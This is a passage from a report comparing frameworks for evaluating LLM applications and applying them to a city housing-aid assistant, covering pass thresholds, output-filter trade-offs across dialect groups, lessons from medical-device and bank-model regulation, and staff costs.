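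Whoever changes a rule should update the leaflet and the expected test answers on the same day, then rerun the questions that depend on that rule.

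## The proposals compared and applied to one product

The proposals for judging LLM applications mostly serve different purposes. Singapore's Starter Kit organises testing before release, Wallach and colleagues check whether a metric measures what its name suggests, and SCU-GenEval measures the effects on people after release. A city could use several of them to assess one assistant.

| Proposal | What it tests | Who sets the threshold | Stages covered | Do people take part? | Can results be compared across products? | How far tried |
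|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter Kit (IMDA) | The whole product and its parts, for five risks | The organisation, before testing | Mainly before release, then retesting | Experts check the grading; user trials are optional | Only if products share a benchmark and a grader | It grew out of tests of 17 products, but nobody collected the scores |
| Reliability metrics (Rabanser and colleagues) | Repeated runs of the same tasks | The organisation | Choice of model, before release, after changes | No | Yes, on the same tasks | 15 models on two benchmarks |
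| ARIA | The whole product, under set prompts, attacks and ordinary use | The organisation | Mainly before release | Yes | No | One pilot with seven applications |
| TEVV-Athlon (NIST) | Whatever the organisation's objectives require | The organisation | Any | If the organisation chooses | Only if organisations share tests | One constructed example |
| Four-level framework (Wallach and colleagues) | Whether a metric captures its concept | Outside its scope | Any, but mostly test design | Yes, in defining the concept | It shows where two measurements differ | Worked examples |
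| SCU-GenEval (Mondal and Bhardwaj) | Changes in what people can do | The organisation | Before and during use | Yes | Only with a shared protocol | One invented example |

A few of these differences would change a team's decision. The Starter Kit is the only one of the six proposals that guides a team through setting a pass mark before testing. A team that ran only an ARIA-style evaluation could collect plenty of evidence and still not know what to do about a bad score.

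Involving people matters when the harm depends on what a user does next. The housing-aid assistant could answer every set question correctly and still leave joint tenants unaware that they must apply together.

NIST (2025) warns that ARIA scores for different applications and tasks can't be compared. To choose between vendors, the city would do better to give both assistants its own questions and apply the reliability metrics to the results.

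The last column should count for less than the others. The Starter Kit has had the most contact with real products, but no one has shown that products tested under any of these proposals do less harm than products tested some other way.

### The assistant at each stage

The city could use TEVV-Athlon's four stages to plan the whole evaluation, and fill in the plan from the other proposals. The pass marks below are invented.

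| Stage | Question | Metric | Taken from | Who decides | What stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Can this model do the work? | Questions out of 100 that it answers correctly in all five runs | Reliability metrics | Technical lead | Fewer than 80 |
| Building | Which part causes the failures? | Share of needed passages that retrieval finds | Starter Kit, component testing | Technical lead | Retrieval misses a passage about a deadline or income limit |
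| Testing before release | Does it make serious errors? | Wrong deadlines and limits in 300 unseen questions; recommendations lost when names change in 500 files | Starter Kit, with definitions checked by Wallach and colleagues' method | Head of housing, with legal staff | One wrong deadline or limit, or a net loss above 1% for any group |
| Limited release | Do residents know what to do next? | Share who can name their correct next step | ARIA, field testing | Head of housing, with caseworkers | Below 80%, or a caseworker's concern that nobody has investigated |
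| Full use | Do eligible people apply successfully? | Completed applications by group; errors in a weekly sample | SCU-GenEval, plus routine monitoring | Service manager, who can switch the assistant off | A confirmed wrong deadline, or an unexplained fall for any group |
| After a change | Has anything become worse? | Old and new versions' answers to the same questions | Starter Kit, comparison with the previous version | Technical lead, or head of housing for a new model | A new error about a deadline or limit |

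The city can use the five runs to learn more about a model than whether it passes when choosing one. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them every time, sometimes or never. Suppose a model passes, getting 84 of the 100 questions right every time, 11 sometimes and five never. The five questions it never gets right may need a missing document or a rule that sends them to a caseworker. The 11 it sometimes gets right need more runs, because the team can't yet tell how often the model gets them wrong.

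The fast-track recommendations fail their pre-release test. In the earlier test with 500 pairs of files, the second group lost a net nine recommendations, or 1.8%, which is above the 1% limit. The 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.3%, so the true loss might be below the limit, but the city has no good reason to assume that it is. The city can still release the part of the assistant that answers questions, if that part passes its own tests.

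The limit applies to the net loss because random changes in the two directions tend to cancel out. If the assistant changed its recommendation on 2% of files when it read them a second time, it would fail a 1% limit on all changes, however fair it was.

In the limited release, the earlier result of 21 residents out of 30 (70%) would stop the assistant from expanding. The team would add the rule about joint tenants and test again with different residents.

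If the city later fixes the recommendations and releases them, it will rely on caseworkers to catch mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, suggests a way to check this kind of safeguard. Under the draft, if the approval logs show that people accept an agent's output by reflex, a claim about how much the agent does on its own fails.

Suppose caseworkers accept 98% of recommendations, usually within ten seconds. The recommendations may be excellent, or the caseworkers may not be reading the files. The city could find out by adding a few test files with wrong recommendations and counting how many the caseworkers reject. If they accept most of the wrong recommendations, the assistant is in effect making the decisions, and its thresholds should be as strict as they would be with no caseworker involved.

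The same draft usefully separates changes that void earlier results, changes that call for a partial retest, and changes that make no difference. For the city, a new model would void all earlier results, a corrected leaflet would require rerunning the questions that depend on it, and a new colour for the chat window would need no test. The team should write this list before the first change arrives, while there is no pressure to release.

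### A stricter filter that refuses more of one group's questions

The plan doesn't settle what to do when two aims conflict. Suppose residents ask 100,000 legitimate questions a year, 80,000 in standard English and 20,000 in a local dialect, and the model drafts a toxic reply to 100 of them. The team runs the assistant once with its current output filter and once with a stricter one.

| In a year | Current filter | Stricter filter |
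|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies that reach residents | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless replies blocked, standard English | 800 (1%) | 800 (1%) |
| Harmless replies blocked, dialect | 400 (2%) | 1,200 (6%) |

The stricter filter spares 30 residents a toxic reply and refuses 800 more legitimate questions, all from dialect speakers.

Under hard gates, the outcome depends on which gates the city has set. If it allows at most 20 toxic replies a year, the current filter fails and the stricter one passes. If it also requires that no group have more than 3% of its harmless replies blocked, the stricter filter fails too. The city then has no acceptable filter and must find another solution. That is inconvenient, but it is better than having only the first gate, because the city would then have adopted the stricter filter without noticing whose harmless replies it blocked.

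Averaging scores always produces a winner, but which option wins can depend on a detail of the calculation. Suppose the city averages safety and helpfulness, and measures helpfulness as the share of harmless replies that get through.

| How the city scores safety | Current filter | Stricter filter | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of toxic drafts that the filter catches | (60 + 98.8) / 2 = 79.4 | (90 + 98.0) / 2 = 94.0 | Stricter |
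| Share of all questions that don't get a toxic reply | (99.96 + 98.8) / 2 = 99.4 | (99.99 + 98.0) / 2 = 99.0 | Current |

Both definitions of safety are reasonable, and a team could pick either without realising it had made a choice. The overall share of harmless replies that get through falls by less than one percentage point, so neither average shows that only dialect speakers are worse off.

An outcome measure records what happened to the residents. Suppose staff phone a sample of the dialect speakers who were refused and find that one in four was eligible for aid and gave up. The 800 extra refusals would then mean 200 lost applications. Even if all 30 residents spared a toxic reply would otherwise have given up, the stricter filter would save only 30 applications, so the city should keep the current one. But this measure counts an insult only if it stops somebody from applying. The city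 would also have to ask residents how they felt they had been treated, and it would have no answers until people had used the assistant.

The best option is probably for the city to use the stricter filter but send blocked replies to a caseworker instead of refusing the question, though none of the three methods would lead to this option on its own. Caseworkers would handle about 2,090 replies a year, or 40 a week, which at five minutes each would take less than three and a half hours a week. Dialect speakers would still be six times as likely to have to wait, so the team would also need to improve the filter's handling of the dialect.

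### Could one framework serve every product?

People who call for a common framework may want a common procedure, common metrics or common thresholds, and they can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others.

The Starter Kit, TEVV-Athlon and SCU-GenEval share a procedure in which a team decides what matters for the product's use, chooses ways to measure it, and only then tests.

A shared procedure helps people see whether two results measure the same thing. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes every measurement task in one form: how much of what, in which outputs, from which kind of use. Its example is the prevalence of stereotyping in an invented search engine's responses to typical users. Suppose one city reports 1% bias in its assistant and another reports 4%. When both fill in the form, they find that the first counted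 recommendations that were lost when names changed, while the second counted refusals to answer questions asked in dialect, so the figures can't be used to judge which assistant is fairer.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* takes the idea further with a standard statement for each agent in use. The statement covers how independently the agent acts, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. A label shows whether the evidence is the institution's own assertion, a test in its own environment, or the same test run by an independent assessor. A separate label marks results that institutions can compare, because even an independent test of one bank's agent provides little evidence about another bank's agent.

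Common metrics are harder, though products can sometimes share a formula when they can't share tasks. Any product with a clear definition of success can report pass^k, but the scores are comparable only if they use the same *k*, the number of runs that must all succeed. An assistant that succeeds 96.5% of the time on every question scores about 90% over three runs and 75% over eight. A buyer could rank products only if they were also tested on the same tasks with the same grader.

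A regulator could also require a metric without setting a threshold. Mondal and Bhardwaj want civil-rights agencies to require that results from automated screening and eligibility tools be reported separately for legally protected groups. The agency could then see a gap between groups without first deciding how large a gap is too large.

The proposals differ mainly over thresholds. If all housing-aid assistants had to meet the same ones, a small city could reject a bad product without hiring an expert, and a regulator could see which products fell short. Vendors couldn't choose pass marks to suit their own results, and residents would have some protection in a city that would otherwise accept a low standard.

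The argument against a common mark is that the harm of an error depends on the use. A recipe chatbot and a housing-aid assistant that are each wrong 1% of the time will each give 1,000 wrong answers in 100,000. Most of the recipe errors spoil a dinner, while some of the housing errors cause a family to lose its home. A common mark of 99.9% would keep a useful recipe product off the market, and one of 95% would allow 5,000 wrong answers in 100,000 about housing aid. Two cities could also agree on every measurement and still disagree about how many errors are acceptable.

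Products of the same kind could still share a threshold for a particular error. Aviation does roughly this. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which doesn't cover lesser faults. Cities could similarly agree that a housing-aid assistant must make no errors about deadlines when tested on a shared, secret set of questions, while each city decides how polite its own assistant should be.

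The aviation figure itself would not help them, because nobody can show such a low rate by testing alone. Aircraft engineers also rely heavily on analysing how an aircraft's parts can fail, and no comparable analysis exists for a language model.

### What medical devices and bank models suggest

Medical regulation shows how thresholds can depend on risk. US law sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines which controls apply, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Many moderate-risk devices reach the market by showing that they are as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. This process resembles the Starter Kit's comparison with similar products, except that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks the comparison.

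The FDA is still asking for advice on generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on an approach that would combine common and specific tests. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), developers would benchmark a device's baseline competency and then confirm its clinical performance in a way that suits the technology.

Oversight would become stricter with a device's independence and the harm a wrong output could do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that products for patients may need tighter controls than products for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise an error. The same reasoning would justify a stricter threshold for the assistant's answers to residents than for its notes to caseworkers.

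The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper is not even draft guidance and proposes no change in policy. The FDA didn't appear to have authorised any generative AI device when the Congressional Research Service wrote its report in 2026.

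The comparison with the city's assistant fails in two ways. The FDA can keep many devices off the market, but no US agency has to approve a city's chatbot before release. Device makers must also report certain injuries, which gives the regulator evidence after approval. A resident who misses an appeal because the assistant gave the wrong deadline may never learn that it was at fault, and so would not report the error.

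US banking has used a common procedure with no common pass mark. In 2011, regulators issued guidance on how banks should validate and oversee their models, such as those that predict which borrowers will default, but set no minimum accuracy for every model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance in April and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, which supervises national banks, describes the new approach as risk-based in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

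The new guidance leaves out generative AI and agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker). The agencies plan to ask for information about generative AI separately. According to KPMG, supervisors will criticise a bank only when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, not merely for departing from the guidance.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, whose authors include a former head of the OCC, argues that the exclusion makes it harder for regulators and banks to discuss agents' risks in the same terms. It warns that if a serious incident happens before a shared framework exists, regulators may respond with crude rules that also block useful products. This is a good reason to agree on a procedure early, though the paper promotes its own framework.

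Bank models are also easier to check than the assistant. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted and can compare the results with its model's predictions. The city doesn't find out which eligible residents never applied after reading a wrong answer. A bank also has a reason to look for errors because it loses money when its model approves bad loans, whereas most of the harm from the assistant's errors falls on residents.

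### What a small team could afford

None of the proposals includes a cost estimate. The times below are rough assumptions for a team of three or four people and exclude time spent fixing faults.

| Step | Assumption | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Define serious errors and set thresholds | Six people meet for half a day | 24 hours |
| Write 300 questions and answers | Ten minutes each | 50 hours |
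| Change names in 500 files and compare | One script, with checks | 10 hours |
| Red teaming | Five people for half a day | 20 hours |
| Label replies to check an LLM judge | 300 replies at three minutes each | 15 hours |
| Watch 30 residents use the assistant | 80 minutes each, with notes | 40 hours |
| **Total before release** | | **159 hours** |
| Grade live conversations | 250 a week at three minutes each | 650 hours a year |
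| Follow up residents in an outcome study | 2,000 people at ten minutes each | 333 hours |

In total, the work before release would take one person about four weeks. That seems plausible compared with Singapore's assurance pilot, in which many pairs of companies and testers spent 50 to 100 hours. Running 300 questions five times would produce 1,500 replies and add only $45 in model fees, assuming three cents per reply.

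Monitoring takes four times as much work as everything before release. A team that budgets only for testing will probably cut monitoring first. Grading 100 conversations a week instead of 250 would reduce the work to 260 hours a year. If the city kept all 50 conversations about appeals, it would have 50 random ones a week instead of 200, and would need four weeks instead of one to collect 200.

A team that can't do everything on the list could start with the meeting on serious errors, then write 50 questions about deadlines and income limits and check the answers with a script, which wouldn't require an LLM judge. IMDA says that red teaming can stand in for a benchmark when an organisation lacks the resources to build one. An afternoon of attacks can reveal faults, but it can't reliably show how often they occur, so the team couldn't use it to show that the assistant had met a percentage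 threshold.

A full ARIA-style evaluation is too much work for most small teams. If each annotation took five minutes, the seven annotators in NIST's pilot would have needed 132 hours in total, not counting training or the time of the 70 testers. Using the 30 residents in the table applies the same idea with less work.

The outcome study is also more than one small city could manage, partly because it needs 1,000 residents in each of two groups. Ten cities with similar assistants could each recruit 200 residents and do about 33 hours of follow-up. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a public database of such results. A city could then learn from other cities' studies whether people who use these assistants complete more applications, and spend its own time checking local deadlines and income limits.
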